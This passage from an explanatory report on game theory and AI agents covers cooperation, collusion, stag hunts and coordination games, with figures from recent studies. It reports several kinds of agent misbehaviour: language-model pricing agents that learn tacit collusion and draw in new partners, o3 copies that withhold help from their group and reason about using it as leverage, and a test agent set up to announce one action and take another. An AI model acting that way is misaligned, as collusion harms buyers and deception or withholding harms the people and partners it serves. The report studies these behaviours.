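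Newer models' cooperation seems to depend more on how the other side behaves. In de Melo and colleagues' study, they cooperated 91% of the time with a generous opponent and 18% with an exploitative one. In the study's harmony game, where cooperating is best for each side whatever the other does, the older models cooperated in only about 60% of rounds and the newer ones in all of them. Some of the older models' defections were therefore probably misunderstandings. However, the newer models differ from the older ones in training and size as well as reasoning, and they still did better in the harmony game when the researchers reduced their reasoning.

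*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that could help each other without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini still withheld help in some runs and treated this as leverage in their reasoning, although the task involved no market. Withholding help gained them nothing in the task itself, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma. An institution whose agent bargains in a routine exchange could lose cooperation that neither side had any reason to refuse.

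*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that a longer record of past rounds can reduce cooperation. Without explicit reasoning, the results were erratic. In one game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time with no history, 0.2% with one past round, 99.3% with three, and 0% with five.

### Framing and memorized games

All these tests share a weakness because the wording of a game can matter as much as its payoffs. Cobben and colleagues wrote 490 prisoner's dilemmas as realistic stories, such as a defense minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. When two copies of the same model played each other, both cooperated in 47% of cases. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose defection, the equilibrium action, about 91% of the time. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories reduced socially best choices by an average of 10.6 percentage points across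 the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

Results for a single model can therefore look contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75% of the stories but defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single rounds. Part of the difference may be that the single rounds included an instruction to maximize its own points and the stories did not. Wording alone can also change a game's moral tone. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two prompts with identical payoffs. One labels the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other describes them as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) cites an experiment in which people's cooperation depended on whether the researchers presented the same dilemma as a community game or a market game.

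A reported framing effect can be a software error, though. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own first release, in which an apparent collapse under a new framing came from a zero that the analysis software had silently inserted. The software had also recorded default values as choices when it could not read a model's answer.

Memorization is harder to rule out because the prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, and a model may recognize it and repeat the standard advice. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is one reason their models did best in that game. Affonso replaced the names of the actions with neutral letters but kept the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and did not test cover stories at scale. Several explanations that de Melo and colleagues collected mention tit-for-tat by name, which could come from either understanding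 the game or remembering the literature.

The hospitals' agents would see stock levels, a deadline and a mandate to avoid running out, not a payoff table, so an agent might inflate an order without recognizing the dilemma. An institution would learn more by testing the exact model and mandate on its own ordering task, with simulated shortages, than from a published cooperation rate.

### When suppliers' agents cooperate

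Suppose instead that two suppliers' agents quote prices to the hospitals. If both quote high, each supplier gets 3. If one undercuts the other, it wins most of the business and gets 5, while its rival gets 0. If both quote low, each gets 2. The payoffs and the 2/3 threshold for sustaining cooperation are the same as before. But here cooperation is collusion, because it keeps prices high at the hospitals' expense.

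The conditions that help two hospitals stay honest also help two suppliers keep prices up. Published prices make undercutting easy to see, and software can respond to it quickly. Frequent price changes also bring the discount factor close to 1. If a firm values a payoff a year away at 90% of one today, its discount factor from one day to the next is about 0.9997. An agent that readily returns cooperation could therefore help the hospitals when it places their orders and hurt them when it sets the suppliers' prices.

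The early evidence came from Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward in each situation. According to *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026), Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that independent Q-learning agents converged on prices above the competitive level. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer extended the finding to language models in 2024. Such agents don't need to be told to collude or to be able to message each other.

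Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the market. Lin and colleagues examined this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, where language-model agents competed over several commodities. If two suppliers divided a market this way, a hospital might receive two quotes for each product but only one serious offer.

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that learning agents kept prices above the competitive level through their bidding, particularly when network limits restricted competition. The researchers present the result as a warning and say it is not conclusive.

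*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* identifies a problem for buyers who look for collusion in bid records. Suppose two suppliers bid for a hospital contract, each bids 90 or 100 with equal probability, and the lower bid wins. If the bids are independent, the hospital pays 92.50 on average. If the suppliers always bid the same amount, it pays 95. Each supplier's record looks the same in both cases, so a test that compares one bidder at a time with a competitive benchmark would miss the difference. Bids from different firms' agents can become correlated in this way without the agents exchanging messages if they run on the same model.

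### Objections to the collusion evidence

Agents in a simulation may charge high prices without having learned to punish undercutting. *Collusion by Mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov) raises the possibility that the algorithms learn poorly and settle on a high price before discovering that a lower one would earn more. If so, better learning might lower prices. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can force one agent to cut its price and see whether the others retaliate and later return to the high price.

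The simulated firms are also often more alike than real ones. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that identical language-model agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when the agents differed in patience (their discount factor) and to 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding sellers or mixing language models with Q-learning agents also broke up the collusion. Differences in model size did not, because the smaller and larger models settled into leader and follower roles. Suppliers' use of different models therefore may not protect hospitals from collusion, particularly in a market with only two or three suppliers.

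Collusion may be hard to stop once it starts. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had begun to collude for a reward continued after the reward ended, even when the researchers told them it had ended. When the researchers replaced one agent, the remaining agent kept colluding, and while the reward was available, it drew in new partners built on other models. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but wiping only part of it often did not. Changing an agent's identity, which weakens cooperation when partners cannot recognize one another, is therefore a poor remedy if one partner still remembers how to collude.

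Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated markets. One real case is the German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing algorithms, but their software predates language-model agents. The experiments make collusion between suppliers' agents plausible, but they do not show how common it would be in actual procurement.

### How competition authorities treat it

Using software to carry out a price-fixing agreement does not protect a firm from enforcement. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance*, a legal briefing, describes a 2016 case in which the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) pursued two sellers of posters on Amazon. The sellers had agreed not to undercut each other and had programmed their repricing software accordingly. When the software malfunctioned, employees complained to each other by email, leaving a written record of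 the agreement.

Liability can also arise without a formal agreement. In the same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Lithuanian travel agencies that used a booking platform with an automatic cap on discounts. According to Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*, agencies that knew of the cap and accepted it could be liable. The ruling matters for suppliers that buy their agents from the same vendor, because a shared system could coordinate their prices even if they never contact each other.

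Agents that arrive at high prices on their own are harder to fit into the law, which has generally required an agreement or some knowing coordination between competitors. The CMA identifies this risk in a paper on AI agents. According to National Law Review's *AI and Consumer Markets*, the authority's established position is that the ban on cartels covers the algorithmic systems a business operates. In *Agentic AI*, written for the law firm Linklaters, Prompers, Ford and Plötz expect regulators to ask whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its agent did. If they do, a supplier would have reason to test its pricing agent against copies of itself before using it, and to keep the results.

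France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined competition in the AI agents sector in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). Singapore's competition commission warned in its first study of AI markets that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices with competitors, according to Xinhua's *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers* (2026). A warning does not establish liability, and both of the 2016 cases depended on what people had agreed or knew. They do not settle how a court would treat two suppliers whose agents learned to keep prices high while everyone at both firms believed the firms were competing.

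## The stag hunt: when cooperation pays only if others join

In a stag hunt, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, an agent does best to cooperate if it expects the other side to cooperate too. Two institutions can therefore want the same outcome and still fail to reach it because each doubts that the other will cooperate.

Suppose two public agencies exchange case files. Each has an AI agent that prepares its filings, and each agent must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to switch to a new shared format. If both switch, their systems can process each other's files automatically. An agency that switches alone pays for the change and gets almost nothing from it. An agency that keeps the old format while the other switches benefits a little, because the files it receives are better labeled. The payoffs below are invented, with Agency A's listed first.

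| | Agency B's agent: move | Agency B's agent: stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency A's agent: move** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agency A's agent: stay** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents move, each agency gets a payoff of 4, and an agent that stayed instead would reduce its own agency's payoff to 3. If both stay, each agency gets 2, and an agent that moved alone would reduce its own agency's payoff to 0. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, but both staying is inefficient because each agency would get more if both moved.

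Let p be the probability, in the view of A's agent, that B's agent will move. Moving is then worth 4p on average, and staying is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Moving is at least as good if:

4p ≥ 2 + p, so p ≥ 2/3

An agent that puts the chance at 60% should stay, since moving is worth 2.4 and staying is worth 2.6. The threshold depends heavily on the payoff from moving alone. If a central office covered part of the cost, raising that payoff from 0 to 1, a 50% chance would be enough to justify moving.

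### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), named two standards for choosing between equilibria. Moving together is payoff-dominant because both agencies get more than if they both stay. Staying is risk-dominant because it has the higher expected payoff, 2.5 compared with 2, for an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to move or stay.

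Payoff dominance and risk dominance agree whenever the probability a player must assign to others cooperating, in order to cooperate too, is below 1/2. When the two standards conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance because they thought rational players who can all see a better equilibrium will expect one another to choose it.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993) supports the opposite answer for players who learn by trial and error. In a large population playing the agencies' game, if everyone is staying, more than two-thirds would have to move by mistake before moving became the better choice for the rest. If everyone is moving, a third staying by mistake is enough to undo the change. Over a long enough time, occasional mistakes therefore favor the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which everyone stays.

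### How numbers raise the bar

A format shared by ten agencies may need all ten to adopt it. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested language models in a game of this shape. Each of ten agents chooses between hunting stag and hunting hare. Hare always pays 12. Stag pays 20 if all ten choose it and 0 otherwise. If each of the other nine chooses stag with probability p, independently of the rest, stag is at least as good as hare when:

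20 × p⁹ ≥ 12, so p ≥ 0.6^(1/9) ≈ 0.945

An agent that thinks each of the nine others is 90% likely to join should still choose hare, because the chance that all nine join is only 39%. With two agents and the same payoffs, believing the other is 60% likely to join would be enough to justify choosing stag.

The table shows the same calculation for two more games from experiments. In the four-agent game, the payoff is 10 for the stag and 3 for the hare. In the five-agent game, from *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), the payoffs are 4 and 2, and the number of agents needed to catch the stag can vary.

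| Agents | Stag / hare / failed stag | How many must join | Belief needed about each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 / 12 / 0 | All | 0.945 |
| 4 | 10 / 3 / 0 | All | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | All | 0.84 |
| 5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | Any three | 0.39 |

The last two rows differ only in the rule for success. Each agency needs much less trust in the others to adopt a format that becomes useful once three of five agencies adopt it than to adopt one that is useful only if all five do.

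These figures assume that the agents choose independently, but ten agents that run on the same model and read the same instructions may all choose alike. If they always did, the chance that all nine others join would equal the chance that any given one of them joins, and the threshold in the ten-agent game would fall from 0.945 to 0.6.

### When each side has its own estimate

The example so far assumes that both agencies know the payoffs exactly. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), showed that very small private errors about the payoffs can leave only one equilibrium, which may be the worse one. Games with such errors are called global games.

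Suppose moving also brings each agency a saving of x whatever the other does, perhaps because its own archive becomes easier to search. The agencies' table is the case where x is 0, and a negative x is an extra cost. If both know x exactly, there are three ranges:

- Below −1, staying is best even if the other agency moves.
- Above 2, moving is best even if the other agency stays.
- In between, both equilibria exist.

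Suppose instead that each agent has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of x, which the other cannot see. If one agent's estimate is just above −1, the other's is about as likely to be lower as higher, and if it is lower, the other agent will stay. So the chance that the other moves is at most about one half. At one half, moving is worth 2 + x, or about 1, and staying is worth 2.5, so the agent stays.

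That raises the level below which every agent stays, and the same reasoning then applies to an agent just above the new level. The level stops rising only where 2 + x equals 2.5, at x = 0.5. The same argument in reverse starts from agents with estimates above 2, who always move, and works down to 0.5. The only remaining rule is to move if the estimate is above 0.5 and stay if it is below.

In the original game x is 0, so both agents stay, although neither doubts that moving together would be better. Each is unsure what the other has seen and what the other thinks it has seen, and this uncertainty is enough to keep them from moving, however small the errors are. The cutoff of 0.5 is also the point where moving becomes risk-dominant, so the argument selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

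Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin extended the theory to large groups and reviewed it in *Global Games: Theory and Applications* (2003). An agent at the cutoff has no reason to think its estimate ranks high or low in the group, so in a group of ten it should treat every number of others joining, from zero to nine, as equally likely. If success needs all ten, the stag hunt succeeds in only one of those ten cases, and the stag is worth 2 on average against 12 for the hare. In the four-agent game, the stag is worth 2.5 against 3, so the safe choice is slightly better. In the five-agent game that needs any three, the stag is worth 2.4 against 2, so cooperation is better.

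The argument depends on the estimates being private. If both agencies rely on the same published figure for x, and each knows that the other does, both equilibria are possible again. A shared cost study could therefore help even if it were no more accurate than the agencies' own estimates.

### What cheap talk can change

The agents could also tell each other what they plan to do. Joseph Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987) showed that non-binding messages can still help players settle on one equilibrium. Such messages should work best when a sender wants to be believed only if the message is true. Two firms that gain nothing from mismatched document formats are in this position, since neither benefits from misleading the other.

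Announcements are less useful in the agencies' game. B's move raises A's payoff from 0 to 4 if A moves and from 2 to 3 if A stays, so A wants B to move in either case. A would therefore announce a move whatever it planned to do, and B learns nothing from the announcement. Robert Aumann made this objection in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990).

The objection isn't decisive, because if A expects B to believe its message, it also expects B to move, and moving is then A's own best choice. But if A doubts that its message will work, it may plan to stay and send the message anyway, in case B moves. A binding promise would remove that doubt.

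In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, talk should fail outright, as the hospitals' promises to order honestly would.

Aumann's objection does not apply to the three stag hunts in the table. An agent that hunts hare in these games gets the same payoff whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by tricking them into hunting stag. In theory, messages can therefore help in these games, but success here would not show that messages also work when an agency gains from the others' cooperation even if it does not cooperate itself.

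### One-word messages between different models

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, ran the four-agent game with four models from different developers: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. They told each agent to maximize its own score over several rounds. In one version, the agents chose without communicating. In the other, each agent broadcast a single non-binding word before choosing.

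Without messages, the mixed groups never cooperated. Groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, had a cooperation rate of 52.2%. With messages, the paired groups coordinated perfectly, and the mixed groups probably came close.

The published numbers for the mixed groups conflict. Madmoun and Lahlou give 48.3% in their abstract, and their main results give 50% for the paired groups. But every agent in the paired groups earned 30 points over three rounds, which is possible only if all of them chose the stag every time. The paper's appendix also reports 100%. The 50% is therefore half the true rate, and the 48.3% probably is too. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author, cites the earlier result as 96.7%, about twice 48.3%.

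The most effective word was "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. "Together" and "cooperate" worked less well, apparently because they did not name an action. For agencies, the equivalent would be announcing the format and the date.

The failure without messages fits risk dominance only loosely. Each of the four agents needed 67% confidence in the others, and a global game with these payoffs would slightly favor the hare, but the agents all knew the exact payoffs. They could only have been unsure how a different model would respond to the same rules, and the better results of the paired groups suggest that this uncertainty mattered. The instructions may have added to it by describing the hare as "the safe, low-risk outcome".

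Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a game where agents contribute tokens to a common pot and can then spend points to punish one another. When agents got back only 0.4 of each token they contributed, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128. The researchers attribute the fall to exploitation and punishment of agents that had signaled cooperation. When agents got back the full value of each token, messages raised both payoffs and contributions, which went from 55% to 100%. This is roughly what theory predicts, since messages raised payoffs only when agents lost nothing by contributing as promised. However, the extra contributions in the first version suggest that the models trusted messages more than they should have in theory.

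People also cooperate more when they can communicate. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* reports this for a stag hunt in which college students had to work out the payoffs by playing. *Communication Enhances LLMs’ Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) found that free messages before play made language model agents behave more consistently, although the wording of the game still affected which equilibrium they reached. More consistent behavior would not help two agencies if their agents consistently chose to stay.

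### Lessons from other games

An agent's expectations can also come from games it played earlier. Madmoun and Lahlou put agents through a series of short dilemmas, had Claude Opus 4.1 write a strategic lesson after each, and added the lessons to the agents' instructions for a longer common-pot game. These agents earned 27.4% less than agents that had played no earlier games. Many cited the lessons as a reason to expect betrayal, and one therefore defected in the first round.

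When the researchers replaced the lessons with generic advice, such as "consider the options carefully", agents that played the same series of games earned 63% more than agents given the lessons. The written lessons, rather than the earlier games, therefore lowered earnings. The final game was not a stag hunt, but low expectations should do at least as much harm in a stag hunt, where cooperation depends entirely on what agents expect others to do. If an agency gives its agent notes from years of price negotiations, the notes could make the agent too pessimistic to join a shared format.

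### Unreliable messages and failed execution

El Mir and colleagues tested the effect of false messages in the same four-agent game, played over five rounds with 20 trials per condition. When no agent was set up to mislead the others, all four chose the stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then made one agent announce the stag but hunt hare every time. The group never succeeded in this condition, but the rules guaranteed that result because catching the stag required all four agents.

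Among the other agents, 98% chose the stag in the first round, but only 43% did in the second, after the first betrayal, and 38% did in the last. An agent could have earned 3 per round by always hunting hare, but these agents averaged 1.5. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on the stag for good and averaged 2.42, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying and averaged 0.45. Qwen and Llama's persistence looks like a clear mistake, because one partner's behavior had given them strong reason to expect the hunt to fail.

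Some models distrusted accurate messages. When El Mir and colleagues repeated the test with other models, GPT-4o often hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. In one case, all the agents had announced that they would hunt stag, but GPT-4o reasoned that differences in how they capitalized "stag" might indicate uncertainty.

The misleading agent gained nothing from its messages, since hunting hare earns 3 whatever the partner does. When it broke its word only half the time, it earned 2.64 per round, less than if it had always hunted hare. The experiment therefore shows the harm from a faulty or hostile partner, but not how often a self-interested agent would mislead.

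Liu and colleagues separated what agents choose from what happens. Each group consisted of identical agents running on one of seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The agents chose in turn and could see earlier agents' reported choices. Software reversed some agents' choices after the model had made them, both in the public record and in the game itself.

In the five-agent game that needs any three to cooperate, the group succeeded in 97% of rounds when the software reversed one agent's choices, but in only 12% when it reversed four agents' choices. With four reversals, the models' original choices would still have been enough for success in 78% of rounds, so the reversals themselves caused most of the drop, and agents losing trust caused much less. Similarly, if two agencies' agents both choose the new format but an outdated export tool keeps sending files in the old one, changing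 the agents' instructions would not fix the problem.

The agents' choices also resembled the threshold reasoning above. Liu and colleagues compared 2,852 choices with a simple rule: choose the stag if the share of agents reporting it is above the level the payoffs require. Three versions of the rule matched 83% to 85% of choices overall, but only about 62% for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest match of the seven. These groups may have been unusually willing to cooperate, because their instructions were to help the group reach the best equilibrium. The researchers also did not run the five-agent game without reversals, so there is no clean baseline.

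### Seeing what others do

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each agent could see. In one arrangement, each agent saw only its two neighbors' messages. When the researchers told the agents about this limit, all four chose the stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers didn't mention it, all four chose the stag in every round. The researchers conclude that coordination failed because the agents reasoned about the hidden messages, and that the loss of information itself did little harm. This resembles a global game, where doubt about what others have seen leads everyone to the safe choice.

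But the two versions differed in other ways. The prompt that disclosed the limit also asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The other prompt left out the number of players. Even when every agent could see every word, groups succeeded in 100% of rounds with the second style of prompt and 70% with the first. Some of the effect must therefore come from the wording, so the experiment only weakly supports keeping agents uninformed.

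Ilami and Heydari let agents watch one another instead of talking. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, played the ten-agent game for 20 rounds. After each round, the agents learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many had chosen hare. The researchers also let some agents see others' individual past choices, varying the number of one-way links between agents from zero to 90.

The links made no significant difference in the stag hunt. Total payoffs, with later rounds discounted, averaged 2,082 with no links and 2,408 with all 90. Ilami and Heydari call the first result near-optimal, but it is only about halfway between the total if every agent had always hunted hare (about 1,540) and the total if every agent had always hunted stag (about 2,566). The agents already knew how many had hunted hare, which may be why individual records added so little.

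In a game where agents could benefit from a common pot without contributing, total payoffs fell from 9,299 to 5,514 when agents could see more of what the others did, because they copied one another's low contributions. Publishing which agencies have adopted a format is therefore safer than publishing how little each contributes to its upkeep.

The ten copies often cooperated without messages, even though their game required a belief of 0.945 that others would join. The four different models never did, in a game that required only 0.67. The payoff threshold alone cannot explain the difference. Copies of one model are more likely to choose alike, and Ilami and Heydari's prompt stressed that everyone earns far more from the stag. Agencies that use different vendors should not rely on a test in which one vendor's agents coordinate with each other.

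### When helping costs nothing

Coordination can fail even when an agent risks nothing by cooperating. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut tested groups of ten copies of the same model. Each copy had tasks that needed information held by the other copies, and all were told to maximize the whole group's revenue. Copies of o3 and GPT-5-mini still sometimes withheld help. This setup is not a stag hunt, because an agent that shares loses nothing even if the others refuse to.

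Perfect play completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, o3-mini reached 50%, and the more capable o3 reached only 17%. General capability did not predict the result across the eight models, although that is a small sample.

The researchers automated one side of each exchange to test whether the models were unwilling to cooperate or unable to. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of perfect play, so it could do the tasks. It reached 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 14% even with every request answered, which suggests that it could not do the tasks.

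The evidence of unwillingness is strongest for o3, because 39% of its written reasoning entries included explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, because it answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version, which a model that was simply unwilling to share should not have done. Its result fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, possibly because they overwhelmed it.

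The remedies worked differently across models. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output. GPT-5-mini gained most from explicit instructions to ask for what it needed, answer requests and submit finished work at once, which doubled its output. When the researchers hid the other agents' progress, Claude Sonnet 4, already one of the better cooperators, did 15% worse, while GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its small output. An agency whose agent fails to share files would therefore need to find out whether the agent is refusing requests or mishandling them before changing the agent's mandate.

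## Coordination when the parties prefer different terms

In a stag hunt, both institutions want the same outcome, but two firms that need a common data standard or contract template often disagree about which one to use, because each would rather keep its own. Suppose a buyer already uses format A and a supplier uses format B. Their agents must each pick a format for a new joint ordering system without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are below, with the buyer's first.

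| | Supplier's agent: format A | Supplier's agent: format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent: format A** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer's agent: format B** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

When two agents each prefer their own firm's format but would rather match than mismatch, they are playing the battle of the sexes. Matching on either format is an efficient Nash equilibrium. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance favors one equilibrium over the other, because the two are symmetric. Goodwill doesn't solve the problem either, because if both agents adopt the other firm's format, they mismatch just as they would if both insisted on their own.

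As with the minimum shares, there is also a third equilibrium, in which each agent chooses at random. If p is the probability that the supplier's agent gives way and picks A, the buyer's agent's two options are worth the same when:

10p = 7(1 − p), so p = 7/17 ≈ 0.41

By the same calculation, the buyer's agent gives way 41% of the time. The agents choose the same format when exactly one gives way, which has a probability of 2 × 7/17 × 10/17, or about 48%. Each firm's expected payoff is 10 × 7/17, or about 4.1. A firm that accepted the other's format would get 7 if the other side expected it to accept.

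### Ways to settle on one format

One format may stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. Format A might be a focal point because most of the industry uses it. But there is no unique focal point if A stands out to one agent and B to the other. That could easily happen here, since each agent's instructions and old files would be full of its own firm's format.

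If the firms face the choice repeatedly, they can take turns, which gives each an average of 8.5 per round. Unlike honest ordering in the prisoner's dilemma, this needs no threat of punishment, because once both agents expect to alternate, an agent that refuses to give way on its turn gets 0 in that round instead of 7. The agents must agree on who goes first, and the choice must be easy to reverse. Firms can use a different template for each contract, but they can't easily replace a data standard every month.

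For a single choice, the agents can use a random signal that both see, such as a coin toss where heads means A and tails means B. After heads, the supplier's agent expects the buyer's agent to use A, so it expects to get 7 by using A and 0 by using B. Each firm again expects 8.5, about twice what it would get if the agents randomized separately. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The last digit of a published exchange rate would work as well as a coin if the firms agree in advance what it means and neither can influence it.

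The agents can also choose terms by following precedent. If both firms used A last year, each has reason to expect A this year. This convention requires only that each agent know the history and expect the other to follow it. It may be unfair, though, because one early accident could leave the supplier with the smaller payoff for years.

Finally, an agent could announce its choice. If only one agent can send a message, this should work, since neither firm gains from a mismatch. If both announce at once, each may name its own format. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) tested messages in this game in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, and the results varied widely by language and model. In English and Arabic, Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without messages, especially when they played only once. The researchers ran relatively few trials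 of this game, but the results are much less encouraging than those from the stag hunt, where one-word messages produced near-perfect coordination.

### GPT-4's failure to take turns

People who play the battle of the sexes repeatedly often end up taking turns. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do the same, using the payoffs in the table above and ten rounds per game. The models were GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models, all since replaced.

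GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round against a program that alternated between the two options. They matched in half the rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by following the program's pattern. GPT-4 did even worse against a program that always chose GPT-4's less preferred option. It matched that program in six of the ten rounds as the first player but in none as the second, where it earned nothing, although the two roles have mirror-image payoffs.

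Akata and colleagues changed the game's labels, currency and cover story, but GPT-4 still did not alternate, so the wording does not explain the behavior. When they gradually changed the payoffs to favor the other option, GPT-4 switched to choosing that option every time.

GPT-4 could recognize the pattern, however. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when it was an outside observer of the same game. They therefore had GPT-4 predict the other side's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 then began to alternate from round 5 and matched the program in 80% of rounds.

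The method also helped in an experiment where 195 people played against GPT-4. Those who played against the prompted version matched its choices more often and scored higher than those who played against the ordinary version. They were also more likely to think they were playing against a person.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses GPT-4's tendency to keep choosing its own preferred option to illustrate how language models handle coordination games. But reasoning models may predict the other side's move without being prompted to, so GPT-4's behavior is weak evidence about the agents that institutions would use now.

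### Newer models

*FAIRGAME* (2025) found large differences among somewhat newer models in a repeated battle of the sexes. By the end of the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. A high match rate does not show that the agents took turns, because they would also match every time if one agent always gave way, leaving its firm with the smaller payoff in every round.

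Affonso tested 25 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and all had coordination rates between 62% and 85%. However, these rates combine two versions of the battle of the sexes with four other games. One of the four is matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a match does not show successful coordination. The combined rates are therefore weak evidence of how two current agents would settle on a format, especially since the frontier models played only against fixed strategies.

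*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model against each other. The copies chose once, without communicating, and knew they were playing a copy. In most two-player games, copies of several models scored above the Nash equilibrium baseline, but in the battle of the sexes, open-weight models scored below it. Larger models did not reliably do better across the benchmark.

A plausible explanation for this weakness is that reasoning alike helps copies when both need to take the same action, as in the stag hunt, but can lead them to different actions in the battle of the sexes. There, they mismatch if both insist on their own firm's format or if both defer to the other firm. They need a rule that ignores which firm prefers which format, such as choosing the format that comes first in the alphabet.

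*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) predicts that in repeated games, agents that consider only the current round will generally fail to reach a particular cooperative pattern that depends on future rounds. Agents that plan further ahead should succeed, but only if something helps them settle on the same pattern. Two firms that want their agents to take turns should therefore probably specify the order of turns in both agents' mandates.

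### Whether different models share focal points

Aharon and colleagues tested language models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version of the task, participants tried to choose the same answer as someone else without communicating. The main comparison covered seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. In this version, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham questions. People often relied on cultural cues, while the models tended to choose whichever Nottingham answer was structurally central.

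Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first answer on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists. Asking models for the answer most salient to humans also made little difference, but asking for the most culturally relevant answer worked much better. With that prompt, mixed groups matched or surpassed people. Firms whose agents run on different models might therefore do better to give both agents the same tie-breaking rule than to rely on them to find one.

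Unlike these questions, another of the study's games involved conflicting preferences. Two players each decide who should get each of several disks on a board. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose receives its value. If they disagree, each loses 20% of its value. The players cannot communicate, but they can see how close each disk is to each player, which suggests giving each disk to the nearer one.

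GPT-oss played against choices recorded in an earlier study of university students. The larger and smaller versions of the model both earned about 28.5 points on average. The human side earned 32.0 with the larger version but only 18.8 with the smaller one. Telling the model to be greedy reduced its average to 27.3 for the larger version and 25.3 for the smaller. An institution that tells its agent to push for its own terms could likewise get a worse result when the other side expects an obvious compromise.

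### Conventions among copies of one model

Agents can also develop a convention just by meeting repeatedly. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues had groups of language models play a naming game. Two agents at a time each chose a name from a list. They were rewarded for matching and could see a record of earlier rounds. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents settled on shared names under various conditions.

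No agent had a stake in which name won, but the results were often far from random. The groups settled on M over Q in all 40 runs, and on X over Y in all 40 runs with that pair. They settled on F over J in 24 of 40 runs, a split that chance could easily produce. When the groups could use the whole alphabet, individual agents favored A before they had any history, and the groups converged on it.

If a model has similar preferences among the names of formats or templates, that quirk could determine which firm gets the terms it wants. Preferences for particular letters also complicate experiments that use letters as neutral labels, because two copies of the model may match by favoring the same letter rather than by reasoning about the payoffs.

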